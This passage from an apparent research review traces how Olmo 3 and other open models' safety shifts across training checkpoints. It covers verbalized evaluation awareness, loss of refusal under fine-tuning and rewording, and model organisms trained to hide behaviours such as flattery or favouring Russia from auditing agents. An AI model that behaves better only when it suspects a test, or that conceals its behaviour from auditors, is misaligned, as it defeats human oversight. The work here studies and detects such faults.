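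One suggested explanation for the DPO results is that the preference data was off-policy, meaning that other models wrote the responses, not the model being trained. Both responses in a pair may be worse than what the model would have written. Suppose an SFT model refuses a request for a poison recipe, while the preferred response in the data gives vague directions and the rejected one gives exact doses. Learning to imitate the preferred response would make the model less safe, even though that response is safer than the rejected one.

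Sun and colleagues trained Olmo's Instruct SFT checkpoint on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which the preferred response is generally safer than the rejected one, but the model became less safe. They point out that even the preferred responses were far less safe than the ones Olmo would have given.

The developers' safety scores allow a rough test of whether the same thing happened in Olmo 3's own DPO stage. Without thinking, Qwen3 32B scores 81.6, well below the Instruct SFT checkpoints at 89.5 (7B) and 92.1 (32B), so learning from it should make Instruct less safe. With thinking, it scores 69.0, slightly above the Think SFT checkpoints at 65.8 and 64.8, so Think should improve a little. As expected, on the developers' measure Think improved at both sizes and the 32B Instruct model got worse, but the 7B Instruct model did not get worse. The rise in Think's unsafe rate in the tests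 by Latif and colleagues doesn't fit the explanation either.

How the Olmo team chose the preferred response may matter as much as which model wrote it. In most pairs, the larger model's response is preferred because that model is more capable. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the preferred responses for topic and for mentions of other developers' models, but left the rejected ones unfiltered. They don't describe checking which response to a harmful request was safer. If the larger model gives useful help with such a request and the smaller one clumsily refuses, training on the pair rewards compliance. To address this kind of problem, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the paper behind Goodfire's findings on Olmo's preference data, proposes using a model's internal features to list the concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses, so that a developer can remove unwanted ones before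 training.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports the view that the choice of the preferred response matters. They trained the Instruct SFT checkpoint on about 16,000 of the DPO pairs, and separately on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. Training on the swapped pairs raised the values associated with refusal and changed the ranking more than training on the original pairs did. Other models had written the responses in both cases, so their authorship alone cannot explain the loss of safety. None of the three studies tested the off-policy explanation directly, which would require having the SFT checkpoint write both responses while keeping the same prompts and the same method of choosing between responses.

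## Following evaluation awareness and harm concepts through many checkpoints

One checkpoint per stage shows which stage changed a behaviour, but not when during the stage it changed or whether it was still changing at the end. A behaviour that appears in the first thousand steps of SFT and then levels off was probably learned along with the format of the training examples. If it is still becoming more common at the last step, more training would probably increase it. Several groups have used the many checkpoints that Ai2 publishes for Olmo 3 to follow a behaviour or the internal representation of a concept through training.

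### Verbalized evaluation awareness in one lineage

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its safety scores overstate how safe it is in use. Reasoning models sometimes write this recognition down ("This appears to be a test"), which is called verbalized evaluation awareness.

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which Goodfire's *Research* page dates to May 2026, Aranguri and Bloom measured how often open-weight models' responses mention that they may be part of an evaluation. They did the study for Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, using about 19 benchmarks. About 3 to 6% of responses contained such a statement, and those responses refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. The rate of these statements roughly doubled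 from Olmo 3 Think 32B to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The two models are snapshots of one RLVR run, about three weeks of training apart, so they share the same base model and the same data for every stage.

In June 2026, two researchers followed the behaviour through the whole 32B Think lineage. They used 444 harmful or adversarial prompts: 100 each from Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that use tools. They sampled eight responses per prompt at each checkpoint. A judge model then marked whether the reasoning considered the possibility of a test, using Aranguri and Bloom's instructions. Because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, the researchers estimated an effective sample size of about 200 for each benchmark and checkpoint. At a rate of 10%, that gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

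At the last of the five pretraining checkpoints tested, about 1.2% of the reasoning texts mentioned a test. By then, the model produced reasoning in the requested format in 68% of responses, up from 0% at the first checkpoint.

The released base model, however, scored about 15%. A reader noticed the gap and had an AI model run the published code on the checkpoints in between. Most of the jump came at the long-context stage. This evidence is informal, and the result is somewhat surprising because mid-training had already introduced thinking traces.

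Evaluation awareness was already high at step 1,000 of SFT and declined slightly over the rest of the stage, so most of the rise came in the first 1,000 steps. Nobody has published measurements from within that period, but cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* provides some weights from it. It is a rerun of the first 100 SFT steps with Ai2's data in the original order, saved at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

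Evaluation awareness was sharply lower at the DPO checkpoint. It then rose again over ten RLVR checkpoints from step 50 to step 2,300, by a factor of about 1.5 on average and 2 to 2.5 on Fortress. The rate fluctuated between checkpoints, and the five benchmarks mostly rose and fell together. Sampling error is unlikely to produce this pattern, so the fluctuations probably reflect real changes in the model, and a researcher who tested only one RLVR checkpoint might catch a local peak.

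The average increase is smaller than the doubling that Aranguri and Bloom found, even though they compared steps 750 and 2,300, a shorter stretch of the same run. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference. Awareness was much higher on bare harmful requests than on Fortress, whose prompts are longer and more realistic, but it rose proportionally more on Fortress.

### Why RLVR might increase awareness

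GRPO reinforces a behaviour when the responses that contain it receive higher rewards than their group's average. Checking whether this happened with evaluation awareness would require the responses the model wrote during training and their rewards, which Ai2 has not published. The rise could mean that the grader gave higher rewards to responses that mention a test, or that such remarks became more common as the model's reasoning became longer and more careful.

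Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, suggest that reasoning models learn to anticipate what evaluators will reward, with evaluation awareness as a by-product. They don't test this explanation. An outsider could sample new responses from the intermediate checkpoints on the published RLVR prompts and score them. This would approximate the missing data but would not recover the responses that actually changed the weights.

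### The fall at DPO

The June study also looked for the source of these changes in the training data by applying the same judge to the responses for 6,735 safety prompts that occur in both the SFT and the DPO data.

| Responses to the shared prompts | Written by | Mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | DeepSeek R1 | 21% |
| Preferred in DPO | Qwen3 32B | 8% |
| Rejected in DPO | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.6% |

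The SFT figure makes the rise during SFT easy to explain, since the model learned to reproduce responses that often mention a test. The DPO figures are harder to explain, because the behaviour became rarer even though preferred responses mentioned a test five times as often as rejected ones. The researchers suggested that 8% is still well below 21%, so the model was trained on many preferred responses that didn't mention a test and learned to mention one less often.

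That would make sense if DPO were imitation. A model that starts at 21% and learns to reproduce data with a rate of 8% should move towards 8%. A reader objected that DPO works on the contrast between the two responses, and supported this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that a response consists only of a yes or no (it mentions a test or it doesn't), and that the two responses in a pair are independent. Let $w$ be the rate among preferred responses, $l$ the rate among rejected ones, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate of the SFT model and $p$ the rate after training. Pairs in which both responses mention a test, or neither does, have no effect on $p$. The remaining pairs give the lowest DPO loss at

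$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{w}{1-w}-\log\frac{l}{1-l}\right]$$

The bracket is positive whenever $w$ is greater than $l$, so the rate should rise whatever the SFT model's starting rate. With $w=0.08$ and $l=0.016$, the bracket is about 1.68. A model that started at 21% would then end at about 59%, even with $\beta=1$, which ties it far more strongly to the reference model than the 0.1 in the earlier worked example.

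The objection refutes the proposed explanation but doesn't explain the fall. Real responses differ in many ways at once, and DPO changes the probability of whole responses. If mentions of a test tend to accompany some trait that the preference pairs discourage, DPO can make both rarer. Dhoot found that open doubt about a planted hint disappeared after DPO, which would fit a general loss of commentary on the prompt. DPO can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair, which is impossible in the yes-or-no model because its two probabilities must sum to one.

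The comparison also covers only the shared prompts, which amount to about 3% of the 200,000 pairs in Think's preference set, and the other pairs could have affected the behaviour too. The researchers examined the data sets that Ai2 labels for its 7B model, but the checkpoints were 32B.

Sun and colleagues predicted value changes from Olmo's preference pairs. Their method could also show whether the pairs as a whole push the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, but nobody has reported trying this.

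More DPO checkpoints would also help. Ai2 released only one, so researchers cannot tell whether awareness fell within the first few steps, as it might if the model quickly changed its style, or declined steadily as the model trained on more pairs. Ai2 also chose that checkpoint from several candidates, and another might have shown a smaller fall.

### Conflicting measurements of the same stages

Two other groups measured verbalized awareness in Olmo 3 at each stage, and neither found a sharp fall at DPO in the 32B model. Feng and colleagues used SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. They found similar rates of verbalized awareness after SFT and DPO, and a substantially higher rate after RLVR.

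*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) collected three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). The table gives the percentage of responses that scored above 0.

| Checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
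| SFT | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Think | 3.2 | 6.1 |

All three sets of results show a rise during RLVR in the 32B model despite different prompts and scoring, so the rise is fairly well established for this lineage. The fall at DPO is not well established, because it was large in the June study, absent in the other two groups' 32B results, and modest in the 7B model.

Nearly all scores above 0 in the table are 1s, which mean weak or ambiguous signs. Scores of 2 or 3 never made up more than 0.6% of responses and were most common in the 32B base model. Heidari and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so they may have missed remarks that came later in long chains of reasoning.

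Different definitions may explain part of the conflict over DPO. The June study's judge accepted some statements about the user rather than an evaluation, such as "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries". A reader pointed out that suspecting a user of trying to get around the model's safeguards is less worrying than recognizing an alignment audit. Feng and colleagues had their judge sort the statements into categories and kept only those about a test. If DPO mainly removed suspicion of users, the June study would record a large fall and Feng and colleagues a small one, but nobody has tested this by applying both definitions to the same responses.

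Another reader questioned whether the June study had used the same judge throughout. According to a draft in its code repository, GPT-5 mini had become unavailable during the project. The draft listed GPT-5 mini as the judge for the SFT, DPO and RLVR responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 for the base model's responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for those of the pretraining checkpoints. A change of judge between the base model and SFT could have produced some of the large jump there. The researchers replied that the note came from an outdated report and that the published results used GPT-5 mini throughout. They had released the responses and the judge's instructions, so anyone can rescore all the responses with one judge. The objection doesn't affect the slight decline within SFT, the fall at DPO or the rise during RLVR, because even by the draft's account a single judge scored those stages.

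### Whether awareness makes a model refuse

Responses that mention a test are more often refusals, but this does not show that the mention caused the refusal. A blatant request for bomb-making instructions will prompt both suspicion of a test and refusal. If a benchmark mixes such requests with milder ones, responses that mention a test will more often be refusals even if the suspicion has no influence.

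The June study therefore compared responses to the same question. It used only the Fortress questions where some responses mentioned a test and others did not, and compared the refusal rates of the two groups. The difference seemed to grow during RLVR but varied a great deal between checkpoints, and it showed no clear trend during SFT. Few questions can qualify for this comparison. If the model mentions a test in 5% of its responses to a question, eight samples will include a mention only about a third of the time, and then usually in just one response, which is compared with the other seven.

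Even among responses to the same question, a remark about testing and a refusal may appear together because the model happened to take the request more seriously in that sample. Editing the reasoning avoids this problem. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that either kept a sentence about being evaluated or cut the reasoning off before it, then let the model continue. In continuations that did not mention evaluation again, a sentence treating the prompt as a safety test raised refusal by 3.9 percentage points. A sentence treating it as a capabilities test raised refusal by 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant. The raw differences in refusal rates between these groups are much larger, at 7.9 and 12.0 points, so the estimate depends heavily on how the comparison is made. Selecting continuations by whether they mention a test again can also introduce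 bias, because the edit affects whether they do. In a separate experiment, researchers inserted statements about being evaluated into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removed them, and found only small changes in the models' answers.

Feng and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences about being tested and the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed those neurons at the average activity measured outside such sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the rate of verbalized evaluation awareness to at most 1.4%, from a range of 12.6% to 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark.

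In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, refusal also fell, even in responses that had never mentioned a test. When Feng and colleagues fixed 30,000 neurons, the refusal rate for those responses dropped from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Of the overall fall in refusal on SORRY-Bench, they attributed 4 to 10% to the loss of written mentions of a test, though that estimate is compatible with zero, and about half to the neurons' direct contribution to the internal direction that drives refusal. The rest could reflect unspoken awareness or other internal changes.

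The same neurons thus serve both awareness and refusal in QwQ-32B, which would make the two appear together even if the written statement had little effect. Feng and colleagues did not repeat this decomposition for Olmo 3, but they found that the number of neurons strongly associated with awareness in that model grew from SFT to RLVR.

By a rough estimate, the written statements can also inflate a safety score only slightly at the rates Aranguri and Bloom reported. At the upper ends of their ranges, if 6% of responses mention a test and the mention makes refusal 18 points more likely, the overall refusal rate rises by $0.06\times 18\approx 1.1$ points. The developers' safety score for the 32B Think model rose by 14.8 points between steps 750 and 2,300, so written awareness at those rates could not explain much of the gain. The possible effect is several times larger on benchmarks where half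 of the responses mention a test, and the calculation ignores awareness that the model doesn't write down.

### The internal representation of being evaluated

Heidari and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness in the models' activations. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they described an ordinary conversation ("You are talking to a real user") or a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator"). For each layer, they averaged the differences in last-token activations between paired prompts to get a direction, and used a prompt's position along that direction as its probe score. They then tested whether this score separated MASK prompts from those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

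The direction separated the two kinds of prompt to some degree in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The Olmo 3 base models already separated them, and separation improved clearly after SFT and then stayed about the same. The direction also changed after SFT and then stayed nearly the same. The directions after SFT, DPO and the final stage had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

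RLVR therefore increased verbalized awareness in the 32B model without noticeably changing this internal direction. The probe also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation between probe score and judge score stayed below 0.19 at every layer, about what random directions achieved. This may be because the probe detects the style of benchmark prompts. The 16 pairs match in style, but MASK and WildChat also differ in topic and length, so a probe can separate them without detecting evaluation.

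Adding the direction to the activations to push the models towards the evaluation side did raise the average judge score, by up to 0.7 on the 0–3 scale for the 7B Think model and by about 0.2 for the 32B model. The effect grew with every training stage in the 7B model. In the 32B model it was largest in the base model, smaller after SFT and DPO, and larger again in Think, although the abstract describes the effect as growing with every stage.

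### Harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints

Stage checkpoints cannot show how a concept such as harmfulness develops during pretraining. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace tracked the concept of harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Twenty-eight come from the first stage of pretraining, five from mid-training and two from the long-context stage. The other four are the base, SFT, DPO and Instruct models.

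They took harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violation, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. For each category $c$ and checkpoint $t$, the direction is the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of prompt:

$$d_{c,t}=\bar a_t(\text{harmful}_c)-\bar a_t(\text{harmless})$$

They tested this direction as a probe on new prompts from the same sources. The AUROC was about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the network was still practically random and could not have had a concept of harm. The two sets of prompts use different words, and a random network preserves enough of those differences for a probe to separate them. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed near 1 for violence and privacy. The untrained network scored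 near chance only when the harmless prompts were cleaned-up versions of the harmful ones, with the same structure. In that case, the score rose with training roughly as one would expect.

Researchers can use early checkpoints to detect a faulty probe. With only the finished model, they would have seen a score above 0.9 and had no reason to doubt it.

The seven directions remained separate. Privacy stayed the furthest from general harmfulness, while violence and non-violent crime stayed close to it. Most of this arrangement formed within the first few thousand steps. Later changes affected all categories at nearly the same time, and the average for harmless prompts moved with them. Maruyama and Pace therefore attribute these later changes to changes in the model's representations as a whole rather than to learning about particular harms.

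A comparison of the general harmfulness direction across checkpoints showed three groups of similar directions: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining together with the base model, and all of post-training. The largest single shift came between the base model and SFT and persisted through DPO and the final model.

Uneven spacing makes such blocks hard to interpret. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at first, then 10,000 and later 100,000. If a direction turned at a steady one degree per 10,000 steps, neighbouring checkpoints would differ by 0.1 degrees early on and by 10 degrees later. A plot with one equal column per checkpoint would then appear to show slow change followed by fast change. Maruyama and Pace note that missing checkpoints can make jumps look more sudden, but that some of the boundaries fall inside evenly spaced stretches, where missing checkpoints can't be the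 cause.

That defence doesn't cover the shift at SFT, because they had no checkpoints between the base model and the end of the stage. If their SFT checkpoint is the Instruct one, the gap is even wider, because two rounds of SFT separate it from the base model. Heidari and colleagues found the same pattern for a different concept, with a large turn between base and SFT and almost none afterwards, which makes the shift more likely to be real. Neither study shows whether the shift happened in the first hundred steps or over the whole stage.

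Maruyama and Pace also added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the finished Instruct model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of prompts. The earliest directions mostly produced incoherent text. Directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate predictably, and those from post-training worked much better. Pushing the activations towards harmfulness made the model refuse nearly everything at some strengths, while pushing them away from it lowered refusal only slightly. Perceived harmfulness is evidently one cause of the model's refusals, but not the only one.

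### Persona vectors from early pretraining

Directions for character traits became usable much sooner. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be cruel, so they described a character named Alex who had the trait or its opposite, and let the model continue the description. They used a judge model to select only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The *persona vector* is the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text.

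To test a vector $v$, they added it to the activations $h$ at one layer while the model wrote:

$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical size of the activations at that layer in the model under test, and $c$ sets the strength of the push as a fraction of $\mu$. Activations change in size during training, so without this scaling a vector could seem to gain or lose influence for that reason alone.

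Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour could barely be induced even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from very early checkpoints had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones but still pushed the finished Instruct model towards the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly a model expresses traits whose directions it already had from pretraining. The experiment supports this for the four traits they tested, but a direction that can induce a trait may not be the one the model uses when it shows the trait unprompted.

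SFT reduced the effect of the impolite vector, and DPO reduced the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors. RLVR reduced them little further. The drop at DPO is compatible with the rise in unsafe answers at the same stage, because a model can become more willing to answer harmful questions while becoming harder to steer into unprompted cruelty.

The 0.22% checkpoint is the first at which the method worked, but the directions may have formed earlier. Before then, the model could not write enough coherent text about Alex to build a vector from. The team repeated the analysis in Apertus 8B, but could not look earlier than the first published checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The vectors were already present there. They generally also worked on the Apertus assistant, except that evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it.

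## Variants tuned further after the standard stages

The checkpoints compared so far come from a developer's own training stages, but anyone who downloads open weights can train them further, and many more variants are made this way. Companies tune small models to reason at length, often by *distillation*, which here means SFT on responses from a stronger model. Others adapt a model to a field such as medicine, or publish community versions for role-play. Some people publish variants with the safeguards removed, so the refusal rate of an official release doesn't hold for every model derived from it. Safety researchers also plant known faults in models to test whether their methods can detect them.

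### Thinking on and off in Qwen3

A reasoning model and an ordinary assistant usually differ in training as well as in whether they reason before answering. Qwen3 models let the user switch written reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif and colleagues compared them at four model sizes, with the same harmful requests and judge as in their Olmo 3 tests. The table pools both benchmarks.

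| Size | Unsafe answers, thinking off (%) | Unsafe answers, thinking on (%) | Paired difference, answer only (points) | Paired difference, answer or reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +6.2 | +10.0 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.2 | +13.4 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 | +5.2 |

The paired differences compare the two modes request by request. For answers alone, they include only requests that received an answer in both modes. The rise is statistically clear at the three smaller sizes but borderline at 8B, where it is a net 28 requests out of 1,626 (exact test p = 0.0535; 95% bootstrap interval 0.06 to 3.44 points).

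When harmful content in the reasoning also counts, the rise is clear at every size. Part of the rise follows from the definition, since with thinking off there is no reasoning to judge. The measure is still relevant for open models, whose users can read the reasoning.

The choice of judge and the wording of the requests had larger effects. The 8B model fulfilled 37.1% of requests without thinking and 58.6% with it, as scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge. Latif and colleagues also rewrote the requests in 20 styles. With the most effective style for each model, the models fulfilled 92.6–95.3% of requests without thinking and 97.9–99.1% with it.

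This comparison isolates the effect of switching modes but not that of reasoning training, because Alibaba trained the same weights to work in both modes, and that training may also have changed how the models answer when thinking is off.

### VibeThinker-3B and its Qwen2.5 relatives

Most reasoning models differ far more from their ancestors. VibeThinker-3B is a small model from Sina Weibo that does unusually well on competition mathematics. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *VibeThinker-3B*. They ran SFT on reasoning traces from stronger models, first on the full data set and then on long, difficult problems. They merged the weights of checkpoints that were strong in different fields. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and trained the model on its own reasoning from those stages. A last round of reinforcement learning improved how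 well it follows instructions.

Latif and colleagues compared VibeThinker-3B with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they treat as its starting point. On SORRY-Bench, 14.5% of VibeThinker-3B's answers were unsafe, against 12.3% of Qwen's. On AILuminate the rates were 18.3% and 15.5%, but so many of VibeThinker-3B's answers were missing that its true rate could be anywhere from 11.7% to 47.9%, so it is unclear which model is safer on that benchmark. A later test collected eight responses to each of 200 requests, and every request received at least one answer. VibeThinker-3B's answers were unsafe 16.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for Qwen's.

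Even if the difference is real, it is hard to interpret because the data, the objective and the source of the responses all changed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is also only a relative of VibeThinker-3B, not the parent it was taken to be. Xu and colleagues state that they started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model specialized in code.

VibeThinker-3B never went through the training that made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct an assistant, so it cannot have lost the refusal behavior taught in that training. Its unsafe rate probably reflects how little its own post-training taught it to refuse. Xu and colleagues list mathematics, code, science, general chat and instruction following as the subjects of their SFT data, with no safety category.

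The same caution applies to distilled models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on responses from its much larger R1. The distilled model gave unsafe answers to 55.2% of AILuminate requests, compared with 10.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it measures a loss of refusal only if DeepSeek started from an assistant model that refused such requests.

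### Loss of refusal under later fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning an assistant can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. A company can therefore make a chat model less safe without intending to, by adapting it to its own innocuous examples.

Latif and colleagues cite later work by Qi and colleagues (2025) that suggests a reason: safety training can act mainly on the opening tokens of a response. If refusal depends largely on the model starting with words such as "I can't", a modest change in the probabilities of those tokens could undo it.

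Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is on preventing or repairing the loss. Some methods identify internal representations associated with safety and limit how far fine-tuning can change them. Others add safety training afterwards. Latif and colleagues cite STAR-1, which fine-tuned a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety. The model's average safety rate on four test sets rose from 45.4% to 93.3%.

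Their own method, ESPG, uses only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, and a judge model scores the copies' responses. The method then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well, while a second term pulls them back towards the starting point:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t-\theta_{\text{start}})$$

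Here $\hat g_t$ is the estimated direction of improvement, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. On VibeThinker-3B, the share of unsafe responses, counting reasoning and answer together, fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull, the unsafe share fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

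These results come from one training run per method, and the same Claude model supplied both the training rewards and the test judgements. Latif and colleagues also note that they still need to test separately whether the tuned model refuses harmless requests. Still, training on so few prompts had an effect, which fits the earlier evidence that safety behaviour belongs to the shallow part of alignment.

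### Model organisms with known training

Researchers plant the fault in a model organism themselves, so they know what a detection method should find. If a method indicates that a model secretly favours one country, they can check this against the training data. The parent model is usually public too, so anyone can compare the model before and after the fault was added.

The *emergent misalignment* models are a well-known example. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B and other models on bad advice about a single subject (medicine, finance or extreme sports). The models then also behaved badly on unrelated topics, so researchers can use them to study how narrow training causes a broad change.

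In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made it possible to vary the training method while keeping the fault the same. They made versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They added each behaviour to one version by SFT on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and to another by SFT on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Both methods used a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen original.

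The resulting models often revealed their trained behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them to conceal it. It trained one version to imitate replies that revealed nothing, and the other with KTO, which also makes replies that reveal the behaviour less likely. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of installing them and two kinds of concealment training give 56 models.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many text openings, which the investigated model continued without a chat template.

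Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with imitation-based secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. Tools that read or change a model's activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group, but lowered it by about 4 points in both groups of KTO models. Testing only the easier group would have suggested that these tools help in general.

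A shared parent also lets researchers train a detector on many variants at once. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct into several hundred models with known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter across these models so that, when attached to any of them, it would make the model describe its own behaviour. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% for the next best. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the real advantage may be only about one percentage point.

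The adapter worked better on behaviours that a fine-tune had introduced than on those inherited from the parent. In two test cases, models described a behaviour in 22% and 26% of responses when it was added after the adapter was trained, but in 8% and 10% when the parent had shown it throughout.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, object that many model organisms are unrealistically easy to detect. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each fine-tuned model and its parent. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

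$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_j^{\text{child}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{parent}}(x_i)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $h_j(x_i)$ the activation at position $j$ of text $x_i$. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the averages revealed its subject. When the team translated them into words, a model that had learned to love cats from sequences of numbers yielded "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A model trained on risky financial advice yielded "stocks" and "investments". Adding the average to the activations made the models write text similar to their fine-tuning data.

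An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what 33 model organisms, including six emergent misalignment models, had learned. It identified the broad objective of 91% of them when it had the activation results and up to five questions, but only 39% without those results, even with 50 questions.

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, and somewhat broader training on one domain left a weaker trace than narrow training did. The traces of narrow training were still readable when the team compared the organisms with the original base model, even though that difference also included all of the parent's post-training.

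Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the corresponding part from the parent model. The loss rose on the fine-tuning data, so the trace had been useful there. On unrelated text, the loss fell in two of three models, which suggests the trace had been making their predictions worse.

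Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the objective. The mixing also made the models learn the planted facts less firmly, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use a detection rate from such models to predict success on a real fault, since ordinary post-training covers many subjects at once. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that AuditBench's models may be easier to audit for this reason. Auditing had a low success rate on their models trained on conversations, which suggests that the problem varies with the training method. Half of those conversations were generic, which may have reduced the traces left by training. Faults that nobody planted avoid the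 problem, but there is no known answer to check the audit against.

### Attempts to make model organisms more realistic

Narrow training can also make detection harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 80 published models from the Pando set, which are versions of Gemma 2 2B trained to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Their chat scores were 85.7% of their parent's, and a judge could often tell their written reasoning from the parent's. Retraining with DPO on the same rules raised the chat scores and made the reasoning harder to tell apart.

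The damage affected at least one detection tool, the logit lens, which reads likely next words from a model's intermediate layers. Its success at recovering the hidden rule improved most in models whose knowledge and chat scores had improved most. Wang and colleagues also examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), which trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to show harmless quirks, using up to seven recipes for each quirk. The logit lens again worked better on models with higher general knowledge scores (a correlation of 0.76). Two models showed a quirk about cake baking equally often, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. According to Wang and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also found that many published model organisms follow instructions less well than their parent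 models.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, because OLMo 2 models trained on such a mixture had worse chat quality and less natural reasoning. Both recommendations may be right, since Minder and colleagues mixed in pretraining text while Wang and colleagues mixed in chat data.

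Wang and colleagues prefer DPO to SFT, followed by merging the organism with its parent:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{parent}}+q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights, and $q$ ranges from 0 (only the parent) to 1 (the unchanged organism). With a LoRA adapter, merging multiplies the adapter's effect by $q$. A lower $q$ restores more of the parent's abilities but also weakens the planted behaviour.

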